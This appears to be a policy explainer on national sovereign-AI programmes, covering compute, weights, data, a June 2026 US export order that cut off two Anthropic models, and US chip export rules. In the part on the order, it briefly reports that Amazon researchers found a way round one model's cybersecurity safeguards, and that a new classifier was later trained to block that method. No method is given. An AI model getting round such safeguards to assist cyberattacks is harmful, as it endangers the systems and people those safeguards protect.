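# What national AI sovereignty programmes secure, and their effect on safety

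## What is sovereign AI, and what is there to control?

Sovereign AI is a state's effort to keep control over the artificial intelligence it depends on. Governments pursue it by building national data centres, paying local teams to train models, protecting national data, backing domestic firms and setting rules on who may run AI in public services. Most of these governments start far behind. Ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier models, the most capable AI systems so far, is in the United States and China, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The index lists one project for January 2023. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) put the total at 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026.

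The label "sovereign AI" covers very different purchases. One government buys imported chips for a data centre on its own soil, while another pays for a model in its own language and runs it on a rented American cloud. A cut in foreign supply would affect a different part of the AI service in each case.

### How an AI service reaches its user

AI models run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do huge numbers of simple multiplications at once. Producing these chips depends on companies in several countries. *Sovereign AI in 2025* (Dale, 2025) estimates that Nvidia, an American designer, has around 80 per cent of the world market. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures Nvidia's chips. TSMC needs lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light, and only ASML, a Dutch firm, makes the kind required for the most advanced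 chips. ASML relies on American components.

A data centre houses the chips and supplies them with electricity, cooling and fast network connections. Chips and data centres together are called compute. Data centres can cause delays as easily as chips can. Cruzes (2026) points out in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* that large sites draw tens to hundreds of megawatts, that grids expand far more slowly than chip orders arrive, and that hardware is useless without enough power and cooling.

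Training produces the model, which is essentially a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI, for instance, has 70 billion. During training, computers run text through the formula, compare its prediction of the next word with the actual one, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the prediction, repeating this over an enormous amount of text. Engineers then refine the model with further examples and people's ratings, and the result is a file of numbers.

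Inference means running that finished file to answer requests. The chips process a question using the weights and produce the answer piece by piece. Training is hard to move between sites because it ties thousands of chips together so tightly. Inference is easier to move because copies of a model can run in many places, though Cruzes notes that they should stay near their users. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

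A model's developer decides who gets its weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but a closed model stays on servers that its developer or the developer's partners run, and customers use it over the internet. OpenAI's leading models are closed, and Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* that a country adopting them cannot inspect or independently retrain them.

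The last part is the application, which is what a clerk or a doctor sees. It might be a chat window that passes requests to the model and adds its own instructions and documents. After launch, developers continue to replace models, retrain them on feedback and connect them to outside services. Singh and Sengupta (2025) warn in *Sovereign AI* that these updates can gradually add foreign dependencies to a model that started out under national control.

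### Five things a state can hold

Every stage in this process depends on something that a state may try to control. Compute is the physical part. A state can buy chips, build data centres, reserve time on a private operator's machines or, at great cost, subsidise chip-making.

Weights are the finished model. A state can pay to train a model from scratch or adapt one that somebody else has released, and adaptation is at least as common. An earlier edition of the CNAS index listed 50 language-model projects, of which 40 disclosed their method. According to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter analysis, 17 of those 40 trained from scratch, 19 built on an existing open-weight model and 4 did both.

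Governments want control of data for two reasons. Text and speech in a national language make a model better at that language, and records about citizens need protection whether or not anyone trains on them. Governments can also trade data. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Iceland exchanged some of its data for access to OpenAI's technology in a partnership to preserve the Icelandic language.

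Talent means the people who can train, adapt, test and repair these systems. Deployment means control over which systems a ministry or hospital may run, on whose servers, under what checks, and on what terms it can leave a supplier.

Most programmes mix several of these, but each tends to focus on one. Dale surveys programmes in the European Union, Britain, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Singapore. Singh and Sengupta describe India's, and Meinhardt and colleagues cover the French security standard for cloud providers.

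| State or bloc | Programme | Control it chiefly buys |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI factories and gigafactories | Compute |
| United Kingdom | Public computing build-out and a national supercomputer | Compute |
| South Korea | State AI investment, with a fund for AI chip firms | Compute, at the chip-making end |
| UAE | Stargate UAE, a computing cluster with OpenAI, Nvidia and other foreign partners | Compute on national soil |
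| India | IndiaAI Mission | Compute |
| India | Bhashini, a national language-data and translation programme | Data |
| Singapore | SEA-LION, a model for 11 South-East Asian languages | Weights |
| France | SecNumCloud, the country's highest standard for cloud security | Deployment |

None of the eight chiefly buys people, whom an early essay on the subject treated as a possible key to the whole contest.

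### From AI nationalism to sovereign AI

In his June 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*, the technology investor Ian Hogarth predicted that progress in machine learning would produce a new kind of geopolitics, with governments backing national champions, blocking foreign takeovers and competing for researchers. He estimated that perhaps 700 people in the world could contribute to the leading edge of the research. He listed nine policies, roughly from most to least common, starting with research funding and ending with the nationalisation of key companies, and he expected governments to move down the list. His main example was DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 for £400 million. Hogarth found it hard to believe that Britain was better off for the sale, and asked whether the government should have blocked it or could still reverse it.

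Hogarth's essay is now outdated on compute. It argued that states such as Germany, Singapore or Canada could in theory compete head to head with the United States and China, because the leading companies were spending only hundreds of millions on compute. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, put the infrastructure plans of the four largest American AI companies at nearly $700 billion for 2026 alone.

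Hogarth's worry about safety has held up better. He feared that a race between states would speed up progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and he called nationalism a dangerous path. Yet he also wanted smaller countries to build up their own strength for a while, because he thought this would make AI more likely to become a global public good, as GPS did. These views are in tension, because the national efforts he recommended would intensify the race.

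Hogarth wrote of nationalism, while the phrase "sovereign AI" came into common use around 2020, according to Dale, in European debates about digital sovereignty and data protection. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made it famous. In November 2023 he told a Paris audience that "every region and every country needs to build their sovereign AI". Three months later, in Dubai, he said that every country needs to own the production of its own intelligence. Caulfield's *NVIDIA CEO*, a post on the company's blog, reported the speech under the headline "Every Country Needs Sovereign AI". Huang had an obvious commercial interest, since any country that took his advice would probably use Nvidia chips in its data centres. By August 2026 Nvidia had removed the word "sovereign" from the post's headline and text, but its *How Nations Are Deploying AI for Strategic Priorities* still recommends "locally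 owned, operated and governed" AI clouds.

### Does sovereignty require ownership?

Definitions of sovereign AI differ in how much control they require. Lee's *What Is Sovereign AI?*, written for Nvidia, describes it as a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. Dale's stricter definition requires control over the whole life of a system, without dependency on foreign platforms. He concludes that arguably only China meets this standard, though he considers the United States sovereign in practice because it can pressure the foreign firms it needs. A standard that arguably only one country meets gives other countries little help in choosing what to buy.

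*Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Tony Blair Institute, a London policy organisation, defines sovereignty as agency and choice, meaning a state's ability to decide deliberately how it uses AI, with real options over infrastructure, models and partners. In the foreword, Tony Blair tells leaders to resist the urge to own every model and data centre. The argument is that self-sufficiency is too slow and too expensive for nearly every country, and that a country that shuts itself off from the best systems ends up weaker than one that depends on foreigners for them. Song and colleagues still want some domestic compute for health care and national security.

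*AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), calls these the "harder" and "softer" notions. Under the softer one, vendors keep the strategic leverage and the government may feel safer than it is.

Singh and Sengupta stand on both sides. They divide sovereign AI into four pillars: data, compute, models and norms, the last meaning local languages, values and cultural priorities. In one passage they count ownership of data centres and chip fabrication as part of true sovereignty, and yet they conclude in favour of "managed interdependence". A small economic model carries them from one to the other. Each pillar gets a score between 0 and 1 that rises with spending, steeply at first and then more slowly, and the four scores combine into one index according to a government's priorities. The score for models also gains from the product of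 the data and compute scores, so money for data does more in a country that already has chips. A separate quantity, openness (O), runs from 0 for isolation to 1 for full international engagement. Its benefits flatten out as g·ln(1 + kO), while its risks grow in a straight line as pO. Balancing the two gives the best level of openness:

O* = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

Here α is the priority a government gives to sovereignty over openness, λ is its sensitivity to risk, p is the penalty for each extra unit of exposure, and g and k set the scale of the benefits. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. A government that gives sovereignty more priority or is more sensitive to risk should open up less.

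Singh and Sengupta take this as evidence that isolation is rarely best. The formula alone does not establish that, because O* falls to zero when λp is large enough, and they give no measured values for g, k, p or λ. Their model also does not settle the ownership question. Its compute score depends on how much a government spends and how well, so imported chips can raise it as much as domestic ones. The risk of a foreign cut-off enters only through the separate openness term.

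The US government, whose law binds most of the suppliers, has offered more than one view of sovereignty. Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the February 2026 summit in New Delhi that real AI sovereignty means "owning and using best-in-class technology". He called full self-containment unrealistic for any country and proposed that countries buy from American companies: "They build it; it's yours." Four months later Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, called digital sovereignty a trap that would leave countries with inferior copies of last year's breakthroughs, according to Consensus Drift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*. At the New Delhi summit, President Macron had praised India for choosing small models that run on smartphones and said that India and Europe "chose independence", according to IAPS's *Takeaways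 from the India AI Impact Summit*.

Part of the disagreement is over the word "sovereignty", which is used too broadly. Real systems mix domestic and foreign parts, and policymakers lack a language for what CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, calls "partial sovereignty". *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) comes closer to providing one with a definition based on operational autonomy. Under this definition, a state must be able to govern important AI systems under its own law and keep enough practical freedom over data, compute, model adaptation and safety controls. Ownership may or may not help a state do this.

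### Location, ownership, law and upkeep

It helps to ask where a system is located, who owns it, whose law binds its operator, and who can maintain and update it. One answer doesn't settle the others, though people often assume it does. Stanford HAI points out that even "compute sovereignty" can refer to the territory a data centre stands on, the nationality of the firm that owns it, or that of the chip supplier.

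Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud is under European control in some respects and American control in others. It serves only Europe, is physically separate from Amazon's worldwide network, and is run by staff who live and work in the EU. Amazon owns all of it through German subsidiaries, which are subject to European law. But Amazon itself is subject to American law, including the CLOUD Act, under which US authorities can demand data that American firms hold abroad. Meinhardt and colleagues therefore judge its legal protection to be narrower than that of locally owned clouds. It also depends on Amazon for upkeep, because it runs on Amazon's technology.

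Two French ventures show almost the reverse pattern. Thales, a French defence and technology group, holds the majority of S3NS, and French telecoms and IT firms own Bleu. Both are structured to keep data under European law and out of reach of American requests. But S3NS is built on Google's cloud, and Bleu on Microsoft's. If Google stopped supplying new software, S3NS would keep its owners, staff and legal position, but its platform would gradually become outdated.

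Malaysia has accepted foreign operators but tried to avoid depending on any one of them. It hosts data centres of both Amazon and the Chinese company Alibaba, so it has an alternative if one leaves. But Huynh (2026) notes in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* that this brings infrastructure on Malaysian soil within reach of both American and Chinese law. Similarly, Singh and Sengupta note that a law can require data to be stored locally and still leave foreign companies free to access and manage it.

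Cruzes distinguishes legal from operational sovereignty. A government may hold every formal right over a system yet have nobody who can see what the system is doing, change it or restart it.

### Three tests, and a hospital

Continuity, renewal and leverage are three tests of control. A country has continuity if a system keeps running after the supplier, or the state whose law binds the supplier (the supplier state), orders it to stop. It has renewal if it can replace the system with an up-to-date one without the supplier's consent. It has leverage if it can change what suppliers or other states do, rather than only withstand it.

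Suppose a hospital's doctors use a foreign company's closed chatbot to summarise records and draft discharge letters. The model's weights are on the company's servers abroad. If the supplier state orders the company to stop serving foreigners, the hospital fails the continuity test at once because the chatbot stops answering. Consensus Drift describes a similar order that the US Commerce Department issued in June 2026, covering two of Anthropic's models. A contract that keeps patient records in the country protects their privacy but doesn't keep the chatbot running. Moving the service into a domestic data centre changes little if the same foreign company operates it, because the order binds the company wherever the servers are.

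If the hospital had instead run an open-weight model on its own computers, with its own technicians in charge, the supplier state could not have recalled the model. The chatbot would have kept working, though perhaps less well than the closed one did. Song and colleagues want this kind of fallback for health care.

Renewal is harder. Treatment guidelines change, attackers find weaknesses, and better models appear elsewhere. The hospital can install a newer open-weight model if some developer still publishes one, or have domestic engineers retrain its current model if any know how. Without either option, the chatbot will keep working but slowly fall out of date. Either way, replacement chips will probably have to come from abroad.

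The hospital has no leverage, and the foreign government would hardly notice the loss of one customer. A health service that bought for every hospital in the country might win better terms from the company, but a contract does not stop a government order. To put pressure on a state, a country needs to control something that the state itself would miss. ASML's lithography machines are the obvious candidate, because others need them and cannot soon replace them. So far, however, the pressure has been on ASML, which may not sell its most advanced machines to China. Dale attributes that ban to the United States.

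## What happened when foreigners lost access to a frontier model in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an order much like the one in the hospital example, barring foreigners from two models made by Anthropic, the American company behind Claude. That night Anthropic switched both models off for all customers worldwide. The order was in force for 18 days.

### From a restricted preview to a worldwide shutdown

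Anthropic had limited access to this line of models from the start. In April it gave an early version, Claude Mythos Preview, only to organisations it had chosen, because the model was unusually good at finding software flaws. Members of the scheme, Project Glasswing, were to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers could exploit them. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) put the membership at roughly 200 organisations, including the US government. According to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026), members came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and health-care bodies.

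On 9 June Anthropic released a successor, a closed model, in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of Glasswing members.

Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report, quotes its main demand, that Anthropic obtain a licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for a breach. Anthropic explained that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that the ban also covered foreigners living in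 the United States, including its own employees.

Anthropic shut out all users, including American customers at home, whom the order did not mention. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States, such as a Canadian engineer in California.

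Lutnick did not explain the danger in his letter. Anthropic understood that officials were worried because Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards on cybersecurity work. It replied that the method was narrow, that it had turned up only minor flaws which other public models could also find, and that no developer can yet make safeguards perfect. It argued that recalling models on such grounds would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

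Officials gave a different account. In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy relays a senior White House official's claim that the controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Outsiders have little evidence to judge the decision by because Amazon did not publish its findings. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* mentions one security researcher who claimed to have seen them and thought the order disproportionate.

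### A private letter with worldwide reach

Export controls let a state forbid or license the supply of goods, software or technology to foreigners. In the United States, the main law for civilian products with military uses is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. BIS usually publishes its rules, but it can also send a company a private "is-informed" letter saying that certain transactions now require a licence, without publishing a rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that Commerce has done this fairly regularly to stop chip and equipment makers from supplying particular Chinese customers.

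Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal provisions that Lutnick relied on. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence where a product might reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Earlier letters had named particular customers, but this one covered all foreigners, so the same ban applied to a British hospital and a Chinese intelligence agency.

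The order was also new in treating the use of a model over the internet as an export, even though a closed model's weights stay on the company's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no underlying technology was transferred. A bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked it.

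Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the weak point in the government's case. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, which is how an export rule can apply to staff in an American office. The essay argues that answering a question probably does not release a model, since the user never sees its weights or code. Commerce could respond that a rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But the same rules exempt ready-to-run programs from the deemed-export provision, even though a skilled engineer can, with much effort, work back from such a program to its source code. By analogy, the possibility of copying a model does not amount to a release.

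No court decided the point. Legion LegalTech, an American firm with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case when access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. Kessler also told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to. Foreign governments therefore had no published rule to plan around, and there was no interagency process in which allies' interests might have come up.

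### Who kept access, and what the others lost

Foreigners and Americans lost the two models together, but they did not get them back together.

| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Anyone, worldwide | A small number of Glasswing members |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations, including their foreign staff |
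| From 1 July | Anyone, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with foreign partners still waiting on 9 July |

Some Glasswing members never lost the older Mythos Preview, probably because Lutnick's licence requirement named version 5 of each model. Cisco and Dragos, an industrial security firm, confirmed that they still had it. But ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was cut off days after Anthropic had offered the EU access following weeks of negotiation. ENISA may have been scheduled to use the newer version, or Anthropic may have been more careful with foreign members. Anthropic declined to comment on who kept the preview.

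Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, as did other companies' models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The order also did not affect open-weight models that people had already downloaded, such as China's Kimi K2.7. These were useful substitutes for some work. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the software flaws in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in that result because it made the order look unnecessary, and the test covered only a few flaws. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, so security teams that lost access to it lost some capability.

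The evidence on costs is mostly anecdotal. Mayur Upadhyaya, who runs the monitoring firm APIContext, described a conversation with the British head of a large cloud company in SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*. By his account, many organisations had set automated processes to use Anthropic's newest model by default, and the processes stopped without warning when the model disappeared. The damage came partly from poor preparation, since a second model could have kept the processes running.

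Legion's Canadian developers lost their tools, and more than a hundred technology and security executives signed a letter complaining that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, warned that a ban by nationality can divide American security teams, which employ many foreigners. The total shutdown avoided this for the first two weeks because no one on a team had the models. When Mythos 5 partly returned, Lutnick exempted the foreign staff of approved organisations and of Anthropic.

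Some claims about harm abroad were overstated. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when access ended, so hospitals are unlikely to have come to depend on it.

Users can also lose access without a government order. In the same month, JPMorgan Chase stopped its Hong Kong staff from using Anthropic's models, as Goldman Sachs had done earlier. heise online attributes both decisions to Anthropic's terms of use.

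### How the models came back

As a first step, on 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved bodies, which included more than 100 American companies and agencies according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He did not lift the restrictions on Fable 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

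On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the 12 June controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Accounts differ on what Anthropic had to do in return. SC Media UK attributes the return of Fable 5 to a new "nationality-verification regime", but neither Anthropic nor the government described one. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) summarises the three undertakings listed in Lutnick's letter: Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a public post in which Lutnick confirmed that no licence was needed any longer, even for deemed exports. After that, Anthropic had no legal reason under the order to check anyone's nationality,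 so the improved safeguards are a better explanation for Fable 5's return.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests. It stops the method in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, but it also blocks more harmless programming work than before. Anthropic promised American officials earlier access to powerful new models, faster warnings about misuse, computing power for joint research, and help with a common industry standard. Foreign customers therefore got back a slightly more restrictive Fable 5, on terms that an American company and the American government had agreed.

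Foreign organisations that wanted Mythos 5, the less restricted model, still had no access when the order was withdrawn after 18 days. Anthropic was still seeking the government's agreement to widen access on 30 June, and Quartz (2026) reported on 9 July that only a narrow set of American organisations had the model.

### GPT-5.6 and control by request

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but offered them only to a small group of partners, about 20 according to Quartz, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI acknowledged in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it limited access at the government's request. No export order required it to do so. Commerce's testing centre evaluated the models while OpenAI's engineers answered its questions, and OpenAI released them generally on 9 July.

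OpenAI complied but objected publicly, writing that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and "global partners". The government had some leverage, though. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show powerful models to the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they did not do so.

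The delay to GPT-5.6 meant that foreign customers could not move to the newer version when OpenAI was ready to sell it. They still had GPT-5.5, and nobody lost a system they were already using. In the terms used for the hospital, this was a problem of renewal, and it arose without any legal order for a foreign government to contest.

### Allies look for a way back in

The British government spent the weekend after the order asking the White House for an exemption. A single anonymous source close to Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Britain got no exemption, and the organisations approved on 26 June were all American. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, had examined both models before their release, which gave Britain early knowledge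 of them but no control over who could use them.

Ministers defended their record in a House of Lords debate on 16 June, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They pointed to £1.6 billion for British AI, including £1.1 billion for hardware. Lord Tarassenko, who declared an interest as an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, wanted the institute to train a national model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". The minister promised to look at the idea but preferred to invest in technologies "that no one else can do without". A cheap national model would not match Fable 5, but it would keep running under an order like Lutnick's. A strong position in hardware might one day make Washington hesitate to issue such an order, but it would not have kept any chatbot running in June.

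After the shutdown, Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, warned that a dependent nation "can be unplugged overnight". Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, also reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, called for Europe to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. The European Commission had published its large technological sovereignty package on 3 June, before the shutdown. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, recommended smaller, more efficient models that need less computing power.

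President Macron sought an arrangement that would let "trusted partners" keep using the most advanced American models. He discussed it with G7 leaders and AI executives at Evian on 17 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). This would have solved the immediate problem, and it might suit a country that expects to stay on good terms with Washington, but Washington could have ended the access at any time. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, instead urged countries to "build out and diversify", and blamed nobody for the episode, according to Bloomberg Government's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026).

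It is unclear whether any of this pressure helped to end the order. Lutnick said it was withdrawn because of Anthropic's commitments, and officials may have been looking for a way to end it anyway.

### What 18 days can reveal about continuity

The episode supports the point of the hospital example about closed models. A US government order stopped two of them everywhere within hours, including in friendly countries. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's clouds also lost access and had to wait for Anthropic to restore it there. American customers lost the models too, although the order did not cover them, because Anthropic could not separate them from other users.

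The June episode is much weaker evidence about how well a country would cope with a serious cut-off. The models were three days old, and good alternatives remained on sale from the same company and its American rivals. Most users faced two and a half weeks with the second-best product. The June losses give no basis for estimating the damage from an order that covered every American model or lasted two years.

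The order also did not test open-weight models. Downloaded copies kept running because nobody tried to stop them, and their users went on buying chips, cloud services and software updates. This is consistent with the claim that such models give continuity, but adds little to the technical argument for it. Eighteen days is also too short for a model to go out of date or for much hardware to fail, so the June order provides almost no evidence about replacing either.

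## What does national computing capacity secure?

Governments buy compute more often than anything else in the name of sovereign AI. It is the physical part of an AI service, and chips in a national data centre look safer than an account with a company abroad. The June order did not test whether they are, because it covered two models and no hardware. How much security the chips provide depends largely on who operates the data centre and what the supplier state can still withhold after they arrive.

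### Where the chips stand, who runs them and who makes them

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu divide control over compute into three levels: how much of it is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. To see which countries have control at each level, they took a census of nine public cloud companies that together hold about 70 per cent of the world market. Three are American (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and three European (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud).

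The census counts cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the nine companies had 225 regions, of which 132, spread over 33 countries, contained AI chips. Twenty-four of those countries had chips good enough for training, and the other nine had only chips suited to inference. The United States had 26 of the 132 regions, China 22 and the EU 27, together 57 per cent. Brazil was the only country in South America with AI chips in these regions, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

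The list is much shorter at the other two levels. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI data centres that a domestic company owned. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a chart based on the study, shows that only the United States and China had chips from domestic suppliers, and that American chipmakers account for more than 95 per cent of the world's AI chips.

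The census has two weaknesses that matter for smaller countries. It counts regions rather than chips, so a region with a few hundred chips counts as much as one with a hundred thousand. It also omits publicly owned supercomputers and, as Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge, local cloud firms, so more countries than it lists probably control some compute through a domestic operator. Its finding about chipmakers is more reliable, because the local firms and public laboratories mostly buy the same American chips.

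In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at operators. They searched public sources on 193 countries and found 775 existing or planned data centre projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion. American companies operated only 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent by value, and 56 per cent by value among projects that mentioned AI. Domestic companies operated 11 per cent by value, but the researchers could not identify an operator for a further 36 per cent, so the domestic share could be several times larger. Their data also stop in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest Gulf projects. The finding that American firms tend to run the most expensive sites is reasonably reliable, but their exact share is uncertain.

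The operator's nationality matters in a dispute because a foreign operator, such as Amazon's European cloud, answers to its home state as well as its host. If Washington ordered an American cloud company to stop serving a country, the company would have to choose which government to disobey, and the June episode suggests it would comply with Washington. The host could send police to take over the data centre, but running it would require staff who knew the system, the administrators' credentials and the cloud company's software, much of which depends on services run from elsewhere.

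### How Washington decides who gets chips

Most countries buy their AI chips under American export law. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but American companies design them and TSMC's factories use American technology. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it also required licences for sales to several dozen other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have imposed licences and quotas on chip sales to most of the world. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, so buyers in countries such as Britain, Canada and India can generally import chips without an individual licence.

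The United States has both loosened and tightened its rules for Chinese buyers. Since 15 January 2026 it has considered licences for some chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming refusal. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists conditions that include sufficient supply in the United States, third-party testing there, and checks on customers and remote access. Quartz (2026) reported that, after the Diffusion Rule lapsed, some Chinese companies may have bought Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. On 31 May BIS (2026) clarified that a sale needs a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever the subsidiary is.

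American export licences can constrain even friendly buyers, as the Gulf states show. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States agreed on a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi (measured by electricity supply), with American companies operating the Emirati sites. The White House announced that, in return, the UAE would invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42, an Emirati AI group, and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. Approval came half a year after the political agreement and covered a fraction of the chips the two countries wanted. The buyers also have continuing duties to the American government, which domestic ownership does not remove because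 they attach to the chips.

American law left a large gap until recently, because a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could still rent time on one in another country. Early in November 2026, Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, reported that American law did not restrict cloud companies from selling compute to Chinese firms. (Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.) Within two weeks, BIS had closed much of the gap with an interim final rule, a type that takes effect before the agency has dealt with public comments. Haslam (2026), in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, says the rule is meant to stop Chinese firms from using the cloud to get around the hardware controls.

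The rule covers chips in data centres around the world, and it drew criticism for how it was made. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

The rule affects countries that host data centres as well as its Chinese targets. An Indonesian firm that owns its building, employs Indonesian staff and breaks no Indonesian law could still lose a foreign customer because of an American rule. Nvidia had already added its own restriction, which *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports as a 51 per cent quota for non-Chinese customers at its overseas cloud partners. A government that builds computing capacity partly to attract foreign business now has less say over which foreign customers it serves.

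The US government changed its approach at least five times between January 2025 and November 2026. National compute plans run for five or ten years, so a government that signs one today cannot know which rules will apply when it orders the second half of its chips.

### Moonshot and the loss of rented machines

The case of Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the open-weight Kimi models, is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a capable developer loses rented compute. Moonshot had been looking abroad for Nvidia chips, mainly for inference, though it also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. The week the remote-access rule came out, Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, The Information reported in *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million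 Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The rule led a lawful supplier and its customer to give up without any chips being seized or switched off.

The rule is only a few weeks old, too recent to have affected Moonshot's models. Moonshot still has its weights, its engineers and whatever chips it can use at home, so it can keep running existing models and training new ones. But with fewer chips, each training run takes longer, and the engineers can test fewer ideas before each run.

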